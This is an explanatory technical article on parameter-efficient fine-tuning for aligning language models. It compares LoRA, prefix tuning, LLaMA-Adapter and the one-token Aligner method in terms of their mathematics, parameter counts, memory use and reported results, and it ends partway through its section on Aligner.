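# Parameter-efficient fine-tuning for alignment: how few trainable parameters can match LoRA

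## How language models are aligned, and what counts as a trainable parameter

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Its predictions depend on its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. A model usually has billions of them. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of text, which is called pretraining. They then train it further, in a stage called alignment, to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, such as safer ones.

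Alignment can change every weight in a model, but it does not have to. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) freezes the original weights and trains only a small added part, called the adapter. The standard method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), typically trains a few million parameters for a model with seven billion. In *Aligner*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained only about 5,000 parameters, most of them in a single vector that every layer shares, and reported results close to LoRA's on instruction following and safety preferences. How small the adapter can be before answers get worse is partly an engineering question and partly a question about what alignment changes inside a model.

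### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that goes back to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In LLaMA 2 7B, the seven-billion-parameter model from Meta that served in many early adapter experiments, the list has 4,096 entries. The vector passes through a stack of layers, 32 in that model, and each layer adds something to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) has a compact formula for this:

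$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the token's vector after layer $\ell$, and the two $\Delta$ terms are the contributions of the layer's two parts, attention and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP, or feed-forward network).

Attention moves information between tokens. Three weight matrices in each layer turn a token's vector into a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the token receives the weighted average of the values:

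$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and dividing by the square root of the key length $d_k$ keeps the scores in a moderate range. A layer runs this calculation several times in parallel, in "heads". Each head works on its own slice of the queries, keys and values, and another matrix combines the results (*Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, 2026). Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of the word "bank". When "water", "mud" and "fish" are nearby, attention shifts its vector towards the riverbank meaning and away from the financial one. The formula lets a key and a value come from any vector, including one that is created in training and matches no real word. Some adapters rely on this.

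The MLP works on each token separately. In the 2017 design it multiplies the vector by one matrix, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

A single weight matrix in LLaMA 2 7B can have 45,088,768 weights, according to *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024). After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

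### From continuing text to answering

A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may well write more questions, because its training data includes lists of questions. An aligned model responds to the question as a request. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) reports a study that measured this shift by counting "answer-like" and "continuation-like" outputs. The original LLaMA needed about 8,000 example instructions before most of its outputs were answer-like.

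Alignment takes very little computation compared with pretraining. For OpenAI's largest InstructGPT models (2022), the two main stages of alignment took 4.9 and 60 petaflop/s-days, together less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3 (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). Yet human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This shows that a small amount of computation can change a model's answers a great deal. It doesn't show whether training a small number of parameters can do the same, because InstructGPT's training could change the model's own weights.

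Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step. Developers collect instructions with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. Wang and colleagues give the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the example answer, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of answer tokens before it. $P$ is the probability the model gives to the right token. A token given probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. Pretraining minimises the same kind of sum over ordinary text. Wang and colleagues point out that SFT trains the model only on good answers, so it never learns how a good answer compares with a worse one.

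Direct preference optimization (DPO) fills the gap with pairs of answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define its loss as

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right], \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

For a prompt $x$, people preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$. The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ denotes its trainable parameters. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy, normally of the model after SFT. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so it is above 1 if training has made the answer more likely. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset, and $\beta$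 sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference.

At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose the model then doubles the probability of the preferred answer $y_w$ and halves that of the other answer, $y_l$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls only to about 0.63, so moving further from the starting model can still lower it a lot. With a larger $\beta$, the same change would lower the loss more and leave less to gain from further changes. Each update raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with most weight on the pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

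The formula comes out of an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. There, developers fit a separate reward model to human rankings, then train the language model to earn a high reward without drifting too far from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best solution to that problem ties the reward $r$ to the two models' probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

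$Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. In the usual statistical model of human choice (Bradley–Terry), the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between the two answers' rewards. $Z(x)$ cancels in that difference, so no separate reward model is needed.

For some tasks, models can learn from a simpler signal through reinforcement learning from a checkable reward. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each one, for instance against the known solution, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. This method needs no example answers or human rankings. Recipes for current models typically combine SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, according to *WildTrace* (2026).

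### What the parameter count measures

A trainable parameter is a number that training may change. In full fine-tuning, every weight in the model is trainable. In PEFT, only the adapter's parameters are trainable, but the frozen weights still take part in every calculation and the error signal still passes back through them. The number of trainable parameters therefore doesn't measure how much computation training takes. Papers lead with this count partly because it is easy to state and compare.

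Memory is the commonest mix-up. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Low-Rank Activation Compression*, divide the memory that fine-tuning needs into four parts:

- the weights themselves, frozen ones included;
- a gradient for each trainable parameter, which gives the direction of the next change;
- the optimizer's running averages, two more numbers per trainable parameter in the common Adam method;
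- activations, the intermediate results that the computer keeps in order to work out the gradients.

Gradients and the optimizer's running averages take less memory when there are fewer trainable parameters. The memory for activations depends mainly on the model's size, the length of the texts and how many texts it processes at once. With large batches, activations can take up nearly all the memory, according to *A Primer on Matrix Subspace Optimization* (2026).

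Most of the memory saved by cutting trainable parameters comes from the first large cut, from full fine-tuning to LoRA. Full fine-tuning of LLaMA 2 7B takes about 60 GB and LoRA about 23 GB, according to *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models*. Further cuts save very little. *FinLoRA* (2024) reports that halving LoRA's parameters on Llama 3 8B, from 4.72 to 2.36 million, saved 0.01 GB out of 31, while storing the frozen base model in 4 bits per weight instead of 16 saved more than 22 GB. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) found the same imbalance in a 7B model, where the LoRA weights took 26 MB and the base model took 5,048 MB even after compression. At four bytes per number, a LoRA adapter of 4.19 million parameters needs roughly 67 MB for its weights, gradients and running averages together, so replacing it with a one-token adapter could save at most that much on these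 items.

Training fewer parameters can even take more memory. *Activation-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Sequence-Compressed Low-Rank Subspaces* (Tenison, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on Llama 3.2 1B. IA3, which trains only scaling factors for the activations, trained 0.01% of the parameters and used 19.83 GB of memory on reasoning tasks, while LoRA trained 0.45% and used 19.06 GB. Prefix tuning and prompt tuning, which train added vectors, used only about 14 GB, but their accuracy was around 40%, compared with 76% for LoRA. These are single runs with a software library's default settings, so the accuracy gap may be partly due to poor tuning. Poor tuning is less likely to explain the memory figures, which depend more on where an adapter sits in the network than on how many parameters it has.

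Parameter count does not determine storage size, because each parameter can be stored in more or fewer bits. In the QLoRA experiments, the chatbots Vicuna and Guanaco each have 13 billion parameters, but Vicuna takes 26 GB and Guanaco takes 10 GB because Guanaco's base weights use 4 bits each. Training may also put far less information into an adapter than its storage space can hold.

The number of trainable parameters also doesn't limit how much a model's behaviour can change. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the internal vectors of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz recount that when the researchers held the direction's strength at ten times its normal maximum, the model brought conversations on any topic back to the bridge and, when asked about its physical form, said it was the bridge. This intervention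 directly changed one quantity and involved no training. It worked because pretraining had already built everything the direction connects to. Conversely, a large $\beta$ in DPO can keep a model close to its reference however many parameters are trainable.

### Why anyone wants fewer

The usual reason to train fewer parameters is to reduce the memory and time that training takes, and LoRA already achieves most of that reduction. It uses less memory than full fine-tuning, and *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* reports that it trains 1.9 times faster.

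A second hope is that small adapters will disturb the base model less. Preference training can lower a model's scores on unrelated tasks, an effect known as the alignment tax. In InstructGPT, reinforcement learning lowered scores on some public language tests. Türkoğlu reports that mixing pretraining text back in reduced these losses but did not eliminate them, and translation was among the tasks still affected. Removing a separate adapter restores the original model exactly, but there is no guarantee that the original behavior is preserved while the adapter is active, as the bridge example should show. The InstructGPT team reduced the losses by changing the training data, so their results are a reason to try small adapters but not evidence that they help.

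The case for customised versions is stronger. A company that wants a model for each of many domains could store a full copy for each, or keep one base model with a small adapter per domain, as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes. The adapter approach is now ordinary practice. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes thousands of specialised models running as LoRA adapters on a shared base, and *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) surveys 62 papers on how to serve them. Zhou and colleagues considered a service that gives each user a different character or reply format, and calculated how many adapters fit beside a 7B model on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Their table includes LLaMA-Adapter, an earlier method that trains separate vectors for each layer.

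| Adapter | Trainable parameters | Adapters that fit on the card |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 4.19 million | 1,200 |
| LLaMA-Adapter | 1.23 million | 4,170 |
| Aligner, ten tokens | 42,000 | 125,000 |
| Aligner, one token | 5,060 | 1.25 million |

(The original gives 4.19K for the ten-token version, evidently a mistake, since the paper's text gives 42K.) The figures are consistent with storing each number in two bytes. The base model then takes about 14 GB, which leaves 10 GB, and a LoRA adapter takes 8.4 MB. The 1.25 million figure is slightly high, apparently because it counts only the shared vector and omits the roughly 1,000 gating factors, which are trained numbers that scale the vector's effect. Including them lowers the total to about 990,000.

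A larger reservation is that the table assumes the card uses one adapter at a time. A running conversation also needs memory, because the model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens. For LLaMA 2 7B at two bytes per number, that comes to about half a megabyte per token. One LoRA adapter therefore takes as much room as 16 tokens of conversation, and about 19,000 tokens across all users would fill the 10 GB without any adapters. Adapters can also be stored off the card. *LLMs in Cloud* describes systems that hold thousands of compressed LoRA adapters in the computer's ordinary memory, or fetch them shortly before a request needs them. LoRA is therefore small enough for a service with a few thousand versions. The difference matters with a million users, whose LoRA adapters would fill 8.4 terabytes and whose one-token adapters would fill about 10 gigabytes.

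## LoRA and prefix tuning: what each one trains and gives up

The adapters that Zhou and colleagues counted differ in where they act as well as in size. LoRA changes the model's weight matrices, while LLaMA-Adapter and Aligner leave them unchanged and add extra vectors to the attention computation, an idea from prompt tuning and prefix tuning. The choice affects how fast the finished model runs and how easily training goes wrong. Researchers disagree about whether it also limits what the model can learn.

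### LoRA

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from a guess: the change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix is much simpler than the matrix itself. LoRA freezes the matrix, $W$, and builds the change from two thin ones:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. $A$ reduces the input vector to $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns those into a change in the output. The rank $r$ therefore limits how many independent changes the adapter can make. The constant $\alpha$ sets their overall strength, and dividing by $r$ makes training start at about the same pace whatever the rank. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that early learning curves for different ranks were so close that the researchers suspected a bug.

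$A$ starts with random numbers and $B$ with zeros, so $BA$ is zero and training begins from the original model. Setting both to zero would block training, because the gradient for each matrix is multiplied by the other matrix. With only $B$ at zero, the first update changes $B$, and $A$ can change from the next step on.

In a 7B LLaMA, a query or value matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. Rank 8 replaces changes to all of them with $2 \times 4{,}096 \times 8 = 65{,}536$ trainable parameters. For two such matrices in each of 32 layers, the total is

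$$65{,}536 \times 2 \times 32 = 4{,}194{,}304$$

which is the 4.19 million in the storage table above. Rank 1 would bring it down to 524,288, still about a hundred times Aligner's count. Even a rank-1 change to one matrix in one layer takes 8,192, so LoRA in this standard form cannot get down to 5,000 parameters at all.

LoRA can work well at very low ranks. When Hu and colleagues adapted the query and value matrices of GPT-3 to WikiSQL, a task of turning questions into database queries, accuracy was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. The choice of matrices mattered more. Rank 8 on the query matrices alone gave 70.4%, while rank 4 on both queries and values, with the same number of trainable parameters, gave 73.7%. They did not expect low ranks to suffice for every task, and gave the example of one in a language that pretraining had not covered.

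*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* reports that LoRA fell well behind full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics at the usual ranks, but better preserved the model's performance on other tasks. A later section covers how much this depends on the amount of training data.

### Prompt tuning, prefix tuning and LLaMA-Adapter

Prompt tuning adds trained vectors only at the input to the first layer, in front of the token embeddings. The frozen layers process these vectors like any other token, so training can change their effect in layer 20 only indirectly, through the 19 layers below it. Ten such vectors in a 7B LLaMA have 40,960 trainable parameters in total.

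*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) directly trains a separate key and value for each prefix token in every layer. Prefix tokens have no queries because the model never needs to compute outputs for them. The real tokens attend to the trained keys and values in addition to the usual ones. In a 7B LLaMA this takes $2 \times 4{,}096 \times 32 = 262{,}144$ parameters per prefix token. Hu and colleagues tested a version that needs half as many, because it trains one vector per prefix token in each layer and uses the frozen matrices to compute both the key and the value from it.

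Li and Liang's prefixes were hard to train because results depended heavily on the learning rate and starting values. They therefore generated the prefix from a smaller matrix through an MLP, trained both, and then discarded the MLP. This means that training updated more parameters than the saved prefix contains. In *Revisiting Prefix-Tuning* (2024), Le, Nguyen and colleagues argue that this method helps because each key and its value come from the same trained vector. In their mathematical model, that sharing lets training find good parameters from fewer examples. Computing the key and value from one vector through frozen matrices also ties them together, without the extra MLP.

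LLaMA-Adapter does it that way. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA-Adapter*, trained ten vectors for each of the top 30 layers of LLaMA 7B, and changed how attention reads them. In ordinary prefix tuning, one softmax covers the prefix and the text together. LLaMA-Adapter computes two and adds the results:

$$t'_i = \text{softmax}(S_{\text{text}})\,V_{\text{text}} + \tanh(g)\;\text{softmax}(S_{\text{prefix}})\,V_{\text{prefix}}$$

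Here $t'_i$ is one head's output for the token at position $i$, $S$ denotes the scores and $V$ the values. Each head has one gating factor $g$, and $\tanh$ keeps its effect between −1 and 1. Because $g$ starts at zero, the prefix has no effect at first, so training begins from the original model, as it does with LoRA. The first update changes only $g$, just as LoRA's first update changes only $B$, which also starts at zero. The prefix vectors begin to change once $g$ is nonzero.

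With 32 heads per layer, the count is

$$10 \times 30 \times 4{,}096 + 30 \times 32 = 1{,}228{,}800 + 960 = 1{,}229{,}760$$

The gates are under 0.1% of the total, but starting them at zero made a very large difference. On ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, a version of the adapter that also takes images as input reached 83.85% on the validation questions with the zero start and 40.77%, about what guessing gives, with a random start. Accuracy also depended on how many layers had prefixes. It was 55.95% with prefixes in the top 10 layers, 73.36% with the top 20, and 81.03% with all 32, slightly below the result for 30. *On Zero-Initialized Attention* (2025) adds a theoretical argument that this kind of attention allows better statistical estimates of the prefix and the gates than conventional attention.

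Aligner keeps the separate softmax and the gates but uses the same prefix vector in every layer.

| Adapter | Where the trained numbers enter | Parameters in a 7B LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | Query and value matrices, 32 layers | 4,194,304 |
| Prefix tuning, ten tokens | Keys and values, 32 layers | 2,621,440 |
| LLaMA-Adapter, ten tokens | Input to the key and value matrices, 30 layers, plus gates | 1,229,760 |
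| Prompt tuning, ten tokens | Below the first layer only | 40,960 |

### Merging, speed and many users

After training, a developer can compute $W'$, store it in place of $W$ and discard $A$ and $B$. The model then has its original shape and runs at its original speed. This was an advantage over the main alternative in 2021, which inserted small extra layers into the network. Hu and colleagues timed two such designs on GPT-2 medium and found them 21% and 30% slower on single short inputs.

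A prefix has no such shortcut. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical classification of 382 fine-tuning methods, separates the two methods on this point. It describes LoRA as selecting a new point in the space of the model's weights, whereas a prefix extends the network. Whether an extension can be folded back into the weights must be worked out separately for each design.

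In practice, leaving a prefix in place slows generation only slightly. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that prefix tuning reduced speed from 39.9 to 38.9 tokens per second on a 7B Qwen model, and from 7.4 to 7.2 on a 72B model. A prefix can also use up room in the context, the stretch of text a model can process at once, but ten positions out of several thousand hardly matter. But on GPT-3, Hu and colleagues saw accuracy drop sharply with more than 32 prefix tokens per layer, or more than 256 tokens in prompt tuning. They suspected that so many artificial vectors move the model's input too far from its pretraining data.

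Serving many users at once used to favour prefixes. Li and Liang pointed out that one batch can run many users' inputs through the same frozen model, each with its own prefix, and thought no other lightweight method could do this. LoRA can also do it if its update is kept separate from the shared weights $W$. The server multiplies every user's input vector $x$ by $W$, then adds that user's own $BAx$. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system built this way, and Thinking Machines Lab notes that the widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang now support it. Keeping the update separate gives up the speed of merged LoRA, which adds no computation when the model runs but can't mix users in a batch, because each merged matrix holds only one user's changes.

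LoRA is also easier to set up than prefix tuning. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA's best learning rate barely depends on the rank and is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. But the lab also found that, in some settings, large batches hurt LoRA more than they hurt full fine-tuning, and a higher rank doesn't help.

### What a prefix cannot change

Prefix tuning performs worse than LoRA by an amount that depends on the task. Hu and colleagues tested both on GPT-2 medium with 0.35 million trainable parameters each. In writing descriptions from data tables, LoRA scored 70.4 and prefix tuning 69.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text. The gap was wider for GPT-3 on WikiSQL, where LoRA reached 73.4% accuracy with 4.7 million parameters, prefix tuning 70.1% with 20.2 million, and prompt tuning 63.1% with 3.2 million.

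Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, offered an explanation that follows from the attention formula. Take one head and the token at position $i$. If its score with token $j$ is $s_{ij}$, softmax gives that token the weight

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}$$

Now place one prefix vector $p$ at position 0. Its score $s_{i0}$ adds a term to the denominator, while the numerators for the real tokens stay as they were. The new weights are

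$$A'_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{i0}} + \sum_r e^{s_{ir}}} = (1 - A'_{i0})\,A_{ij}$$

where $A'_{i0}$ is the weight that now goes to the prefix. Every real token loses the same fraction. Suppose a head gave three words the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the prefix takes 0.2. The three words are left with 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08, and the first still has exactly twice the weight of the second. No choice of $p$ can alter that ratio.

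If the head's output was $t_i$ without the prefix, it becomes

$$t'_i = (1 - A'_{i0})\,t_i + A'_{i0}\,W_V\,p$$

with $W_V$ the frozen value matrix. The added vector $W_V\,p$ is the same for every text, and the text affects only how much of it the head mixes in. Training the query and key matrices, by contrast, changes the scores themselves and can make the head look somewhere else. LoRA can do this too, within the limits of its rank.

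A prefix of several tokens can add several directions, and could mix them differently for each text. But Petrov and colleagues found that attention to trained prefixes was split among the prefix tokens in nearly the same way whatever the input. LLaMA-Adapter has the same restriction. Because it uses a separate softmax for the text tokens, the attention weights on them within a layer don't change at all.

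All of this holds for a layer whose inputs stay the same. In a deep model, a prefix in one layer alters the vectors that the next layer reads, and so can alter attention there. Petrov and colleagues worked this out for two attention layers with nothing in between. Write $\mu$ for the added vector $W_V\,p$, and $H$ for the next layer's query and key matrices multiplied together. Apart from scaling factors, the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ in that layer is now a sum of four terms:

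$$\mu^\top H \mu, \qquad t_i^\top H \mu, \qquad \mu^\top H t_j, \qquad t_i^\top H t_j$$

The last term is the original score. The term $\mu^\top H t_j$ can raise or lower the attention that token $j$ receives, so the attention pattern can shift. But none of the new terms compares the two tokens with each other. Fine-tuning can change that comparison because it can change $H$.

They tested the consequences on very small transformers. One with a single layer and a single attention head learned to sort ten digits in ascending order and got 91% of sequences right. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while a one-token prefix scored 0% on the same task. Attention plots show that the prefix failed because the head still attended to the smallest digits first.

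Another model had been trained on four tasks in equal proportions: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two. With no hint about which task was wanted, it did each about a quarter of the time. A one-token prefix could select any of the four with 90% to 98% accuracy. In a larger model, a prefix could also combine two known tasks, sorting in ascending order and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But accuracy was only 1% on a new task, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. If a pretrained model can already follow instructions, a prefix only has to select that ability.

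Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, find a similar limit without looking at attention patterns. They trained small networks to predict flips of coins with every possible bias. Six trained prompt vectors adapted such a network almost perfectly to one coin that lands heads 20% of the time, but not to an even mixture of two coins, one at 20% and the other at 80%. A prompt acts as evidence about which coin is being flipped, and more evidence narrows the prediction towards a single coin. Training the weights could overcome this limit.

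Both papers leave open that a single vector can have a substantial effect. Petrov and colleagues prove that a transformer with suitably built weights can produce any sequence of a given length when given the right vector. They also tested an existing model, LLaMA 7B. Putting each of its 32,000 vocabulary tokens first produced 24,426 different continuations, while an incomplete search over trained vectors found 46,812.

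### Whether this is why prefixes do badly

One of Petrov and colleagues' experiments fits poorly with the attention explanation. On the digit-counting task, a rank-1 LoRA reached 92% in a four-layer model, while a prefix with the same number of parameters got 0%. But they applied LoRA only to the MLPs, so every query and key matrix stayed frozen, just as with a prefix. The comparison shows that LoRA can make better use of the same parameter count, but not that frozen attention was the obstacle.

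Wang and colleagues reject that explanation for large models. They trained 32-token prefixes on LLaMA 2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5 3B with a dataset of emotions in online comments. When they plotted last-layer attention among the real tokens, leaving out the prefix and rescaling the rest, the pattern had changed a great deal. They also compared internal vectors in layer 18 of the Qwen model before and after training, using a similarity score on which 1 means no change. The score was 0.998 with LoRA and 0.824 with the prefix. It fell from 0.880 with a 16-token prefix to 0.796 with a 64-token one. Prefixes did badly even though they changed the model more than LoRA did.

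This is consistent with the theorem, because prefixes in earlier layers have already changed the vectors that the last layer receives. But it is evidence against the theorem as an explanation for poor results in deep models. That evidence is weak, because the attention plots cover only one example text from each of two datasets and the similarity score measures attention only indirectly.

Their own explanation is that the prefix and the text compete inside one softmax. If the prefix is long, it takes weight away from the text, and the model responds less to what the user wrote. If the text is long, the prefix's share shrinks and so does its effect. PrefixMemory-Tuning therefore takes the prefix out of the softmax and adds a separate term to the head's original output $o_i$:

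$$o'_i = o_i + \phi(q_i)^\top M$$

Here $q_i$ is the token's query, $\phi$ is a simple fixed function and $M$ is a trained matrix. The added term can now vary much more from token to token, but this takes 16.9 million trainable parameters on LLaMA 2 7B, about as many as LoRA at rank 32.

The main tests use tiny training sets, with one example for each possible answer. These are the accuracies on LLaMA 2 7B Chat, in percent:

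| Task | Training examples | Prefix tuning | LoRA | PrefixMemory-Tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an emotion | 28 | 5.6 | 36.2 | 45.2 | 32.7 |
| Sorting encyclopedia entries | 14 | 61.3 | 90.1 | 92.7 | 92.6 |
| Working out dates | 6 | 21.3 | 67.4 | 71.2 | 38.8 |

The paper gives LoRA's rank as 64, but an appendix lists the same scores under rank 32. Across both models, PrefixMemory-Tuning beat LoRA by 8.1 points on average and prefix tuning by 29.4. It also beat LoRA in preference training with 10,000 examples on Qwen2.5 3B. DPO raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of instruction following, by 4.66 points with PrefixMemory-Tuning and 3.52 with LoRA.

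These results show that a method descended from prefix tuning can compete with LoRA at a similar size. They are weaker evidence of why the original method failed, because the new design both removes the competition and adds a far more flexible trained matrix. The learning rate may also matter. The paper lists only one, 0.00002, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained LLaMA-Adapter at 0.009, which is 450 times higher. A prefix that starts from random values and barely changes during training would disturb the model a lot and help it very little, which is the problem the zero-start gates were meant to solve.

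Wang and colleagues did not test LLaMA-Adapter, and their objection largely does not apply to it. In LLaMA-Adapter, the text keeps its full attention weight however long the prefix is, and the prefix's total weight depends on the gate, not the length of the text. Aligner shares both properties, so the poor scores of ordinary prefix tuning are weak evidence against Aligner.

### Where LoRA works best

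Hu and colleagues applied LoRA only to attention matrices, partly for simplicity, and many later papers did the same. Thinking Machines Lab tested this choice on Llama 3.1 8B, trying a range of learning rates for each version. LoRA has 0.25 billion parameters at rank 256 on the attention matrices, and 0.24 billion at rank 128 on the larger MLP matrices. The MLP version learned clearly better despite being slightly smaller, and adding attention matrices did not improve it further. The lab saw the same ordering on a larger Qwen model, on a small set of reasoning examples, and in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

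Those adapters have about sixty times the usual 4.19 million parameters. A developer of Hugging Face's PEFT library repeated the comparison at more ordinary ranks, in a code change that SemanticDiff's *Method comparison* reproduces. Rank-32 adapters on the query and value matrices reached 48.2% test accuracy. Adapters on the MLP matrices did better at rank 10, which was chosen to match the parameter count.

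Where LoRA is placed affects what it means for a smaller adapter to match it. Zhou and colleagues compared Aligner with a LoRA baseline of 4,194,304 parameters, exactly the size of a LoRA on attention matrices alone. An adapter that matches this baseline has matched LoRA in its 2021 placement, but the same number of parameters in the MLPs might have performed better.

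## One prefix token shared by every layer

In Aligner, every layer computes its keys and values from the same small set of trained vectors (prefix tokens), whereas LLaMA-Adapter has a separate set for each layer. When the shared set contains only one prefix token, the attention calculation simplifies so that each adapted layer adds a fixed vector to every token in the input, whatever the text.

### Why a global component

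The design started from a distinction between form (format, tone, style) and knowledge or ability. Zhou and colleagues count a task as form adaptation if a suitable prompt could in principle achieve it. They provisionally include human preferences, because a prompt can make a model answer like people with different moral values. They reasoned that form guides the whole process of applying knowledge, so an efficient adapter for form should act on the whole model through one component. They were also motivated by safety, because developers might be able to control a model's values separately from its abilities if a few numbers could hold those values.

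This intuition doesn't by itself favour one shared vector over thirty separate ones, which also reach every layer. A shared vector has to be useful at every layer with the same numbers, so it is more surprising when an adapter works with one than with separate vectors. Whether its success is evidence about form and content is a harder question, which a later section discusses.

### The calculation in one layer

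Let the trained set $P$ contain $N$ vectors $p_1, \dots, p_N$, each as long as the model's own token vectors. In layer $\ell$, the frozen key and value matrices turn each of them into a key and a value:

$$\tilde{k}^\ell_n = W^\ell_K\, p_n, \qquad \tilde{v}^\ell_n = W^\ell_V\, p_n$$

The vectors $p_n$ are the same in every layer, but the matrices are not, so each layer gets different keys and values from them. Attention then compares the query $q^\ell_i$ of the text token at position $i$ with the prefix keys alone, and averages the prefix values:

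$$\tilde{A}^\ell_i = \sum_n a_{in}\, \tilde{v}^\ell_n, \qquad a_{in} = \frac{\exp(q^\ell_i \cdot \tilde{k}^\ell_n / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q^\ell_i \cdot \tilde{k}^\ell_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Meanwhile the layer computes its ordinary attention output over the text, $\hat{A}^\ell_i$, with its own softmax. The gate $\beta^\ell$ scales the prefix part, and the layer adds the two:

$$A^\ell_i = \hat{A}^\ell_i + \beta^\ell \tilde{A}^\ell_i$$

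The sum continues to the MLP as usual. (Aligner's published equation multiplies by $\beta$ directly, without the $\tanh$ in LLaMA-Adapter.)

In Aligner, the gradient for the shared vector is the sum of the gradients from all the adapted layers, each multiplied by that layer's gate. Each vector in LLaMA-Adapter gets its gradient through only one layer's matrices.

### Counting to 5,056

One token in LLaMA 2 7B is 4,096 numbers. The equation above has one gate per layer, which would bring the total to only about 4,130, but Zhou and colleagues report 5.06 thousand. That total fits one gate per attention head, as in LLaMA-Adapter, with 32 heads in each of 30 layers:

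$$4{,}096 + 32 \times 30 = 5{,}056$$

It also fits their appendix, where they connect the token from "Layer 2" onwards, if the layers are numbered from 0. They found this starting point slightly better in preliminary experiments but did not test the alternatives extensively. Ten tokens take $40{,}960 + 960 = 41{,}920$ parameters, which the storage table above rounds to 42,000.

The parameter count grows slowly with model size. LLaMA 2 13B has 5,120-dimensional vectors and 40 layers with 40 heads each, so the same layout, again skipping two layers, would need 6,640 parameters.

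One-token Aligner has 243 times fewer parameters than the standard LLaMA-Adapter, but only part of that reduction comes from sharing the token across layers. Cutting LLaMA-Adapter from ten tokens per layer to one would leave 123,840 parameters, about a tenth of the usual number, and sharing that token across layers would reduce the count by a further factor of 24. Comparing one-token Aligner with a LLaMA-Adapter that has one token per layer would isolate the effect of sharing, but the main experiments use the ten-token version.

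### With one token, attention drops out

If softmax has only one score $s$ to work on, the result is

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}} = 1$$

for any $s$. The text token's query and the prefix token's key affect nothing except $s$, so they no longer matter. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, the whole method reduces to

$$A^{\ell,h}_i = \hat{A}^{\ell,h}_i + \beta^{\ell,h}\, W^{\ell,h}_V\, p$$

The added term is the same at every position $i$ in every text, whether the text is a question about cooking or one about weapons.

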